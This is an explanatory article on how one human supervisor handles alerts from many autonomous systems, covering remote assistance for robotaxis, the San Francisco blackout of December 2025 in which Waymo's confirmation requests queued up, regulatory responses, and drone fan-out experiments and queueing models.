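# Alerting one human supervisor to many autonomous systems: priority, context and warning time

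## What a supervisor does when a machine calls for help

In supervisory control, a person oversees machines that mostly run by themselves and steps in when one cannot go on. The supervisor plans a task, gives it to the machine, watches, intervenes when the machine needs help, and learns from the result. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe these five functions as a cycle in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Sheridan lists six in *Automation* because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. Supervisory control is older than driverless vehicles. One air traffic controller can look after many aircraft because the pilots do the flying, and routing the aircraft and keeping them apart leaves the controller gaps in which to attend to the next one.

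More recently, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have started to run cars without drivers in large American cities. One person may also supervise drones, ships or software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little instruction. The supervisor may have little to do for most of a shift until a machine meets something it cannot handle and sends an alert, a signal that the person needs to notice something, make a decision or act. A shared cause can set off many alerts at once, as happened when requests from robotaxis piled up during a blackout in San Francisco.

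### What a machine can ask for

Sometimes the supervisor only has to answer a question. For example, a driverless car stops in front of a dark shape that its software cannot classify. A person at a desk looks at the camera picture and answers that the shape is a shadow, and the car drives on by itself. SAE International's standard J3016 calls this remote assistance and defines it as information or advice that a distant person gives, in response to an event, so that a driverless vehicle can continue its trip. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers and brakes in real time.

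Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the person's input enters the vehicle's software. Input to the car's perception or planning is assistance, and the car still drives. Input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The supervisor's equipment doesn't determine which it is. For example, a supervisor could turn a steering wheel to show how to get around an object, and this would be assistance if the car treated the movement as a hint about the object and planned its own path. Shi and colleagues add that if the supervisor's answer leads the car to ignore an object it had detected, or to enter an area its software would have avoided, the car may no longer be able to prevent a collision there. The supervisor then has to keep watching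 until the car is through, which can take much longer than giving the answer.

A machine can also propose an action and ask for permission. For example, a car may suggest a path around a parked lorry, or a software agent may ask before it deletes a folder. Road engineers tend to class these approvals as remote assistance too, but they pose a separate problem for the designer of an alert, who has to decide what the machine does if the supervisor doesn't answer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of ten levels of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues reproduce, has a level at which the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next level up, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. An overlooked request therefore delays the action at the first of these levels and lets it go ahead at the second.

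Mitchell and colleagues review experiments in which Ruff and colleagues had people supervise four simulated drones and varied the length of the veto period. Shorter periods increased workload and worsened performance. When people learned what the computer was about to do, they did it themselves by hand, which the designers had not intended. This suggests that they either did not trust the computer's recommendations or did not really evaluate them.

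The most demanding call requires the person to take control. This is called a takeover, and the takeover time is the number of seconds from the alert to the person's first effective action. Experimenters have measured it in automated cars. If the person is far away, a takeover means remote driving, which takes the supervisor's full attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich express this demand as a fraction, in which the effort of interacting with one robot is divided by the sum of that effort and the time for which the person can ignore the robot. When someone drives a car, that time is close to zero, so the fraction is close to one. A supervisor who drives one vehicle for three minutes leaves all the others unsupervised during that time.

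### From alert to action

Whichever of these the machine asks for, the supervisor has to notice the alert, finish or drop the present task, find the right machine, understand its situation, decide, and act. Much of this sequence comes from Olsen and Wood's 2004 conference paper *Fan-out*, which proposed four components as a working hypothesis: choosing the robot that needs attention, recovering its context, solving its problem and expressing the command. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, divide the handling of a single robot in nearly the same way, and add that a supervisor of several robots neglects the rest while attending to one.

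The supervisor must first notice the call, and can miss it without anyone being aware. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator with several drones and found that the operator's loss of awareness caused the most delay. Van Berkel, Skov and Merritt varied the number of robots and the presence of warnings, and found that people were more likely to look at alerts shown explicitly on the display.

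A display can help a supervisor notice a fault sooner without helping them understand it any faster. The clearest evidence comes from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), in which five experienced military drone operators monitored the health of five simulated drones. At first the operators called up one drone's form at a time and compared its numbers with a paper checklist. Porat and colleagues then put all the forms on the screen together and used colour to mark each value as normal, a warning or a fault. With the new display, operators detected most faults in about five seconds, but finding the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, did not get faster. Five people is a small group, but a difference between seconds and minutes is hard to put down to chance, and it suggests that coloured markers give supervisors little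 help in deciding what to do next.

The operators could see that something was wrong, but they lacked the rest of situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined the term at three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor who switches from one vehicle to another has to rebuild all three levels for the new vehicle. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, call this the context-switch cost and treat it as a separate bottleneck from sending video from many cars. The usual screen makes it worse. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, many interfaces scatter the information over camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps, and the operator has to piece the scene together mentally.

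Workload is the amount of mental processing that a task requires. A supervisor's workload is low during long periods of quiet monitoring, when attention drifts, and then rises suddenly when the supervisor must act quickly. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much the kind of machine matters. Eighteen students and research staff watched short simulated runs of either a car among eight other vehicles or a drone among fourteen others at three altitudes, and reported approaching hazards. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. A vest that signalled the hazard's position by vibration raised their awareness ratings in both settings without raising their workload ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings follow a person's confidence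 more closely than actual knowledge. Each participant also watched one vehicle, not a fleet.

Giving a command usually takes less time than deciding which command to give. Olsen and Wood found that expressing commands was a minor part of the interaction when one person handles several robots, so a quicker button saves little if the person must still study the situation before pressing it. The effect of an action can lag far behind the action, though. In a power station or a chemical plant, many minutes or even hours may pass before most of the response to a control action is complete, according to a National Academies Press volume on supervisory control. The supervisor of such a slow system therefore has to act long before the danger arrives.

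All these steps have to fit into the time budget, which is the time that the machine leaves between the alert and the moment when a person must have answered or be in control. For each call, the condition is:

**wait in the queue + notice + finish or drop the present task + find + understand + decide + act ≤ time budget**

A designer needs to know both the person's takeover time and the machine's time budget to tell whether an alert comes early enough. Mitchell and colleagues use the term wait time for all the time a vehicle loses because the supervisor is busy elsewhere, has not noticed it, or is still working out the problem. The sum already includes the time to notice and work out the problem, so only the queue, the time the supervisor spends on calls ahead of this one, needs to be added.

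### Two vehicles and twenty seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vehicles A and B call for help in the same second. Each call leaves 20 seconds to respond and needs 12 seconds of the supervisor's attention, so the supervisor could answer either one alone in time. The supervisor takes A first and finishes at second 12, then starts on B and finishes at second 24, which is 4 seconds too late.

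Switching between them makes things worse. Suppose the supervisor spends 7 seconds on A, mostly on understanding the scene, then switches to B. B gets its answer at second 19. By then the scene around A has changed, and if the supervisor has to start over, A gets its answer at second 31, so one vehicle still misses its deadline, now by 11 seconds.

With equal time budgets no order saves both vehicles, so the order decides only which one fails. That can matter a great deal if A is standing in a car park and B is rolling towards a junction. If A instead leaves 30 seconds, the supervisor can save both by taking B first, finishing B at 12 seconds and A at 24. If the supervisor takes A first, B still fails. The designer therefore has to decide which call comes first, and that ranking needs both the harm a late answer would do and the time that remains. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011),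 in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, warn that an operator who does not get to high-priority tasks in time can bring about a catastrophe, and argue that the system has to help direct the operator's attention. Existing scores may include only part of what a ranking needs. The language model in *FleetAgent* gives each car an urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 is a safe and efficient manoeuvre, 5 is a safe but inefficient one and 10 is an immediate safety problem. That scale measures danger but not the seconds remaining, so two cars that both score 10 would tie even if one had twice as long as the other.

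If both vehicles again have budgets of 20 seconds, but each needs 10 seconds of attention instead of 12, the supervisor finishes at 10 and 20 seconds, just in time for B. Saving two seconds per call helps more here than any ranking. Pressing the button takes little time, so the saving will mostly have to come from finding the machine and understanding its situation faster. The choice of what to show the supervisor therefore matters for speed as much as for clarity. *FleetAgent* offers a short written account of the scene, the car's plan and the risk in it. Peng and colleagues measured the quality of those texts on a labelled driving dataset, but this doesn't show whether a text gets a real operator to a correct decision sooner than a picture does, and the time saving depends on that.

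A visible count of the seconds left shows the supervisor which vehicle to answer first. In the case with budgets of 20 and 30 seconds, two identical chimes would leave the supervisor to guess, and half the guesses would be wrong. Where both vehicles leave 20 seconds and each needs 12, the count shows at second 0 that only one of them can get a proper answer in time. The supervisor can then pass B to a colleague or tell it to stop. If a stop command takes 2 seconds, the supervisor can stop B, turn to A and finish at second 14. B is delayed by some minutes, but neither vehicle passes its deadline without an answer.

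### If nobody answers

That rescue works only if B can stop safely. A safe fallback is what a machine does when no answer comes, and it determines how serious it is to miss the time budget. Shi and colleagues list a safe and comfortable stop after a lost connection among the safety functions of a remotely operated car. On a quiet street, such a stop turns an emergency into a delay, but a car stopped on a level crossing, in a motorway lane or in front of a fire station is itself a hazard. The same car can therefore have a safe fallback on one street and none on the next. An alert that gives only the seconds left, and not what will happen when they run out, omits information that may decide which machine the supervisor should help first.

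An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and wait as a car can. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. A drone with rotors can hover, but hovering drains the battery and does not avoid other traffic. In the simulation that Wang and colleagues built, the drone hovered while others approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, which would take them a little over three seconds to cover. An aircraft therefore has to fall back on circling, going home or landing somewhere, each of which needs energy, working controls and clear air. Mitchell and colleagues write that waiting for a person may not be critical for a ground robot that clears mines, but can be extremely hazardous for an unmanned aircraft.

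Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a Predator, a large military drone, that crashed in Bosnia in 1999. Ice formed on the aircraft, an unusual flight condition, and the extra work for the operators pushed the aircraft's wait past the critical level. Mitchell and colleagues believe, in hindsight, that automatic flight control would have prevented the accident. The case is more troubling for anyone who hopes to put one person in charge of several aircraft because, by their description, it took a crew of three to control one Predator.

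## The San Francisco blackout and the queue of robotaxi requests

A driverless car can usually stop if nobody responds to its request for help, but in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 the stopped cars were the problem. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo stopped at some of the dark junctions and waited for a person to confirm that they could cross. They sent more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly.

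### 20 December, hour by hour

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases it also requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and reported no notable difficulties for the first hours of the outage.

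*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's emergency management, fire and police departments, describes earlier trouble. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it to make room for other crews. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because its facilities were losing power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started phoning Waymo's hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews.

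At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car. City staff phoned the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews anyway. Dispatchers phoned at 5:43 to have it removed, and one was still on hold at 5:53.

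Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, almost an hour after the surge began, and told its cars to park or return to a depot. Reports to the city about robotaxis peaked later, between 6 and 8 pm. Reports could still rise after the suspension because it did not free cars that were already stuck, and cars heading to a depot may still have had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

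### What the figures count

According to Waymo, 829 of its vehicles operated in the outage area "for some amount of time" between noon and 11 pm. Waymo did not give the number present at any one moment, which must have been lower. The vehicles made 1,593 stops that meet the commission's definition of a stoppage event, a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. This happened at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

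The count does not show how many of these cars were waiting for a person, although the definition suggests that all of them were. Waymo says that it includes stops in congested traffic and behind other stationary vehicles, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether help was necessary. Waymo has an interest in a smaller number, but its point is fair, because any car in a gridlocked street may stand still for two minutes. The 96% figure does not distinguish a car that drove on after two minutes from one that drove on after half an hour, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026 misreported the 1,593 stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

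SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city's figures are probably too low, since SFMTA warns that its staff put their duties before paperwork. It also warns that the effects of the blackout are hard to separate from those of the stalled cars.

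The hotline figures are more direct evidence of a queue. Dispatchers made 31 calls between roughly 3 and 8 pm, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, or about five minutes each. The city believes they spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The 911 centre received about 40% more calls that day than on an average day, so the calls to Waymo took up dispatchers' time when they were busier than usual.

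### Why the requests arrived together

On an ordinary day, robotaxis send requests for unrelated reasons, such as an odd roadworks sign in one place and a badly parked van miles away, so the requests are spread out over time. Suppose, with invented rates, that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour at random moments and that an agent needs 30 seconds to answer each one. On average, 25 agents would be busy. Because the requests are independent, the number of busy agents would usually vary by about the square root of that average, here five, so a staff of 70 would almost never have a queue.

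If the lights then fail in one city and 829 of those cars each send a request every two minutes, they need 207 agents at once. This hardly changes the average number of requests over a year, so a company that staffs for the average, even with a generous margin, is unprepared for an alert flood, in which one cause sets off more alerts than people can handle.

US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, and all seven replied by letter, including Waymo and the driverless truck maker Aurora (2026). Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected mileage to make sure it has enough agents. Those projections don't account for blackouts. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines.

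That comes to about 43 vehicles per agent, but this is not the kind of ratio that experiments on fan-out measure, because Waymo's agents do not monitor cars. An agent takes a request from a common pool, answers it and is then free to take another. Waymo wrote that the average answer takes "a matter of seconds", and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. This may well be true on ordinary days, but at a dark junction the car waited for the answer, so a late reply held up the car and everyone behind it.

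Waymo had chosen this caution deliberately. Its lawyer Jack Stoddard said at a hearing that Waymo wrote the confirmation rules early in its deployment to favor asking, and that they had worked in smaller outages (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The rules had not changed by December, but the fleet had grown, and an outage produces more requests when more cars are inside it. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If 70 agents were still on duty, each would have 64 vehicles, though Waymo expects the number of requests per mile to keep falling and says it will adjust its staffing accordingly.

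Nobody outside the companies can check this. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies refused to tell him how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility, a shuttle company, replied that no standard way of counting exists, so the numbers could mislead. This objection has some merit, since Waymo's requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. But working out how large a surge a given staff can absorb requires the rate of requests, and a company could give it to a regulator in confidence.

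Waymo's record on secrecy does not help its case. On 9 January its lawyer told the commission that even the number of stopped vehicles was a trade secret, but Waymo published it three weeks later. Its letter to Markey lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential but gives the figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles. At the March hearing Waymo again declined to give the city the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation.

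### An illustration with 829 requests

This example is hypothetical and does not reconstruct the evening. If all 829 vehicles sent a request in the same second, and each of 70 agents answered one request every 30 seconds, the agents would need twelve rounds, and the last vehicles would get an answer after about six minutes. The average wait would be a little over three minutes, and about 550 vehicles would wait more than two.

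In the real surge, the 829 vehicles were never all waiting at once, which would shorten waits. But the 70 agents (a figure from two months after the blackout) serve every city where Waymo operates, and Waymo sends a request only to an agent certified to handle it, which would lengthen waits. If only 35 of them could answer this kind of question, the last vehicles would wait twelve minutes.

A single burst of this kind would be over in minutes, while the jams lasted for hours. One likely reason is that a car which gets its answer drives on to the next dark junction and may ask again. Suppose that it drives for two minutes between junctions and asks at each one. The 70 agents give 140 answers a minute, so each of the 829 cars gets one answer every 5.9 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and the other 3.9 waiting. As long as every agent is busy, the rule is:

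**wait per request = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests**

A trip past ten dark junctions would take about an hour instead of 20 minutes. If half the cars left the area, the wait at each junction would fall from 3.9 minutes to about one minute. Halving the time spent answering each request would have the same effect.

### Shortening the queue

Adding agents is a poor remedy. In the illustration, it would take 415 agents, six times as many as Waymo had, to answer every vehicle within a minute, and most of them would have little to do on other days. At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could have enough remote operators for an emergency that comes without warning.

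Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. Its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, announced a software update that gives every car information about regional outages so that it crosses dark junctions "more decisively". The post also reported that Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a safety check, and it has not published how often an agent's answer stopped a car from doing something dangerous, so outsiders cannot tell how fewer confirmations affect safety. The update also depends on Waymo knowing where the power is out, and it does not address earthquakes or floods.

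Some requests will remain, but when many cars send the same one, a person could answer it once for all of them. Waymo has moved in this direction too, with a system for marking a whole region as blacked out. In the illustration, one 30-second answer would replace 829, and one would still be enough however large the fleet became. But a mistake would also reach every car. Dark junctions differ, too. On 20 December, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of them, and there a car has to follow the officer, not the four-way-stop rule. A shared answer should therefore confirm only that the signals are out, and leave the rest to each car or to an agent who looks at that junction.

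The order in which agents answer the remaining requests matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, speculated that poor systems for triaging and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move before answering the rest would help. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival cannot see which cars need to move first.

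Ranking the cars by what they block would delay the other cars very little. Suppose one car in twenty, about 41 of the 829, is blocking an ambulance, a bus or a line of other robotaxis. All 41 would get an answer in the first 30 seconds, and the ranking would add at most 30 seconds to any other car's wait. Knowing what each car is blocking is harder, because its cameras may not show that the ambulance three vehicles back is on an emergency call. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational issues, but SFCTA's summary does not describe how the system ranks them.

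Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started to have trouble. He told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. The arithmetic above supports him, since removing half the cars cuts the waiting by far more than half. But suspending service early takes taxis away from people when trains have stopped running, and the same policy would have stopped service unnecessarily during earlier, smaller outages.

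The trigger is hard to choose. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, but by its own account that rise came only at 5 pm. The fire crew at the substation had found a car in its way at 2:20, and the hotline calls began at about 3. A trigger based on the size of the outage, or on calls from the city, could have worked hours sooner. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, describes a gentler version in its letter to Markey, in which it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary.

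Emergency services need a way to bypass the queue, because a dispatcher has information the car lacks, such as that a fire engine is waiting behind it. They nominally had one, a hotline, but a separate telephone number helps only if separate people answer it, since a blackout floods the hotline as well as the agents. San Francisco had had trouble with the hotline before. On 8 June 2025 dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. Waymo has since increased training for the people who answer. Dedicated staff would be expensive because they would rarely get calls, but few should be needed because there are far fewer fire engines than robotaxis.

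These remedies would matter less if a waiting car first got out of the way. Smith has argued for years that SAE's J3016 should set minimum requirements for a safe stopped state, because a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is not safely stopped.

### The jams of 4 July 2026

The next big jam, which had a different cause, came at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, where more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area and blocked it for hours (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). Mayor Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the show, and that by the end they stood in travel lanes and had trapped public shuttles. Waymo said that batteries died while the cars sat in heavy traffic, and tow trucks had to remove several of them (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination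 Needed*, 2026).

If that is right, the December software update could not have helped, because the signals were working, and faster answers from agents could not have recharged the cars' batteries. There would have been too few tow trucks and too little clear road for them to drive on. Both events still disabled many cars in one place at one time, and in both the cars delayed each other. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described lines of robotaxis in which the first does not know what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights". Waymo has not published whether its remote assistance queue also backed up on 4 July.

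### What regulators require

San Francisco cannot set its own rules for driverless cars, because in California that power belongs to the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. In a rulemaking that the commission opened in August 2025, the city has asked for mandatory emergency plans, scaled to fleet size, and for public data on the number, length and place of stops. A state law, AB 1777, covers how robotaxi companies must deal with first responders at emergency scenes, and the city expects Waymo to keep its cars out of the zones that officials mark there. In July 2026 Lurie was still asking the state for standards requiring companies to show, before deploying their cars, that they can handle large crowds and unusual traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles can act quickly, though. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars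 had driven into construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Markey's office found that no federal standard governs remote assistance. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices, and said he was working on legislation. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It called the failure to respond to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, which makes it a defect for developers to fix rather than a rare accident. Carrier Management (2026) noted that the letter named no companies or incidents. The letter also created no new rule, but NHTSA asked for solutions by the end of the month and threatened to use its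 enforcement powers. That November, Waymo issued a recall because its cars did not respond properly to officers directing traffic by hand, as officers do in any large blackout.

Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies just south of San Francisco, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July 2026. The bill would require companies to provide emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline, give officials a way to close areas to driverless cars, and have NHTSA write national emergency standards. When KQED reported on it, the bill was still a proposal and included no money for training public safety staff. Waymo already had a hotline in December, so the hotline requirement would change little unless the standards also set a maximum time to answer.

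## Drone experiments on how many machines one person can handle

Waymo's agents answer requests from a common pool, but in most drone research one person keeps the same few machines for a whole mission. The usual estimate of how many machines that person can look after is called fan-out, and its basic form needs only two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back above that level.

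*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes how neglect time can end suddenly, when an engine fails, or gradually, when a navigation system drifts until the aircraft is off course. In the gradual case, neglect time depends on how much drift the people in charge will accept. A stricter limit shortens neglect time and lowers the fan-out, even with the same machine and operator.

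### The basic estimate

Olsen, Goodrich and Wood developed the formula for ground robots:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a drone works well on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a person's time. In each 75-second cycle, the operator is free for 60 seconds, which is enough to attend to four more drones at 15 seconds each. The fan-out is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, and each drone takes up a fifth of the operator's time.

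Five such drones would keep an operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would keep them busy 80%, so a 70% limit already reduces the estimate from five drones to three.

The formula also assumes that drones call for help one at a time and that the operator answers each call immediately, never sits idle while a drone needs help, and always turns to the drone that needs it. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, write that these assumptions cannot hold. People can switch quickly between complex problems but solve them one at a time, so a queue forms whenever two drones call close together.

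Random timing alone can produce such a queue. Suppose 60 and 15 seconds are only averages and both times vary exponentially, so many are short and a few are very long. With five drones, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 19 seconds before the operator turns to a drone that has called, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. With three drones, the average wait is about 7 seconds.

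### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding wait time, which they divide into three parts:

- The interaction wait is the time a machine loses while the operator is already attending to it, working out the problem and giving the command. It is short when a person steers by hand, and can be long when the person has to plan a new mission.
- The queue wait is the time a machine loses while the operator deals with other machines.
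- The unnoticed wait is the time before the operator realises that the machine needs anything. It can last from seconds to minutes, and it can grow when the operator is overloaded and also when the operator is bored.

The corrected formula is:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue waits + unnoticed waits) + 1**

The formula has no separate term for the interaction wait because the interaction time already includes it. If the drones in the example also wait 5 seconds in the queue and 10 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out is 60 ÷ (15 + 5 + 10) + 1 = 3, down from 5.

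The correction is circular, because it uses waiting times that depend on how many machines the operator has. In the random-timing example, the 19-second queue measured with five drones gives a fan-out of 2.8, even if the operator notices every call immediately. The 7-second queue measured with three drones gives 3.7 for the same operator and the same kind of drone.

The formula also counts waiting time as time the operator has used. While drone B waits in the queue, the operator is working on drone A, so the same seconds count as both A's interaction time and B's wait. When the operator hasn't noticed that a drone is waiting, they may be doing nothing. The corrected estimate is therefore probably too low.

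### Four simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the 12 were reserve officer trainees or active-duty military, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. The drones flew a prepared plan by themselves. The operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened, avoided threat areas and, at most levels of automation, armed and fired the weapons. They also answered questions from a simulated commander. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

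Each person worked with one of four levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table of text and times |
| Passive | Drew the same schedule as a coloured timeline for each drone |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to relieve them |
| Superactive | Used the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

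The unnoticed wait was the longest, with a mean of 263.7 seconds, against 81.5 seconds for the interaction wait and 35.0 seconds for the queue. Cummings and Mitchell do not state whether these means are per event or per session, so the proportions are more useful. The unnoticed wait made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In typical cases, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

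Operators may have already noticed the problem during part of this wait. The software recorded waiting time whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was not doing a task, which it judged from mouse clicks and time stamps. An operator who had seen the problem and was still deciding which drone to deal with could look the same in this record as one who had missed it. This matters to designers because a louder alert helps only the operator who missed the problem.

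Including the waits lowered the fan-out estimate for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. A 36% cut would reduce the five drones in the example to about three, and a 67% cut would reduce them to fewer than two. The estimate fell by 36% even at the superactive level, where the computer did the arming and firing.

The active level did worst, which Cummings and Mitchell had not expected. Operators responded to the highlighted busy periods by trying to perfect the schedule up to 15 minutes ahead. This added to their work, because moving one target's time often created a new conflict elsewhere, and meanwhile they lost track of what the drones were doing. The experiment had only 12 people, three at each of the four levels, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that so small a group limits how far the results generalise.

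### A limit that people exceeded

Crandall and Cummings checked the formulas against an observed limit. Twelve people, most of them students, directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robot still inside. People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight. They also lost clearly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

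The basic formula's estimate of how many robots one person can handle rose almost linearly with the size of the team used for the measurements. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between teams of two and eight, but neglect time changed a great deal. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight, they left each robot alone until it arrived, and sent the robots deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator's habits, and a company that measures it with two machines per person may get a misleading figure for eight.

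The corrected formula gave much the same estimate whichever team size supplied the measurements, but the estimate was below the four to six robots that people managed. This is a problem because Cummings and Mitchell offer the correction as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. It may still work as a cautious starting point, but a designer can't use it to show that a larger team is impossible.

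### A queueing model of the operator

Carl Nehme, a doctoral student of Cummings at MIT, replaced the formula with a simulation in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009). The simulation treats the operator as a single server who handles calls one at a time in a set order. Calls come from the vehicles, the surroundings or the operator's own wish to change a plan. The program draws each arrival and handling time at random from distributions fitted to data. It adds a delay for calls the operator has not noticed, which is longest when the operator is either very busy or nearly idle.

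The data came from 74 people who each spent ten minutes supervising five simulated vehicles over the internet. The vehicles travelled to places of interest, where the operator had to find an object, such as a car or a swimming pool, in a camera image. One group supervised five identical drones. The other groups supervised mixtures of drones and underwater vehicles, and one mixture included a high-altitude drone that needed only a click from the operator.

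Nehme's program reproduced the average waits, workload and scores of all three groups to within the statistical uncertainty of the data. That was a weak test, because the inputs came from the same people. Nehme then used data from one mixed group to predict the other two groups. The prediction was accurate for the identical drones, but it was wrong about workload and score for the team with the high-altitude drone, because people who were less busy spent longer on each search and answered calls in a different order. The predicted average wait for that team was right only because the two errors cancelled.

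Instead of giving one limit, the simulation shows what each extra drone adds and what it costs. These are Nehme's figures for teams of identical drones:

| Drones | Objects found | Average wait before a search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 39.4 |

Nehme excluded six and seven drones because they kept the operator busy more than 70% of the time. To choose among the rest, Nehme weighted objects found at 60% and short waits at 40%, which made four drones the best number. With the same data, equal weights give three drones, and 80% on objects found gives five. The best number therefore depends on how much a late answer matters, and measuring the operator cannot determine that.

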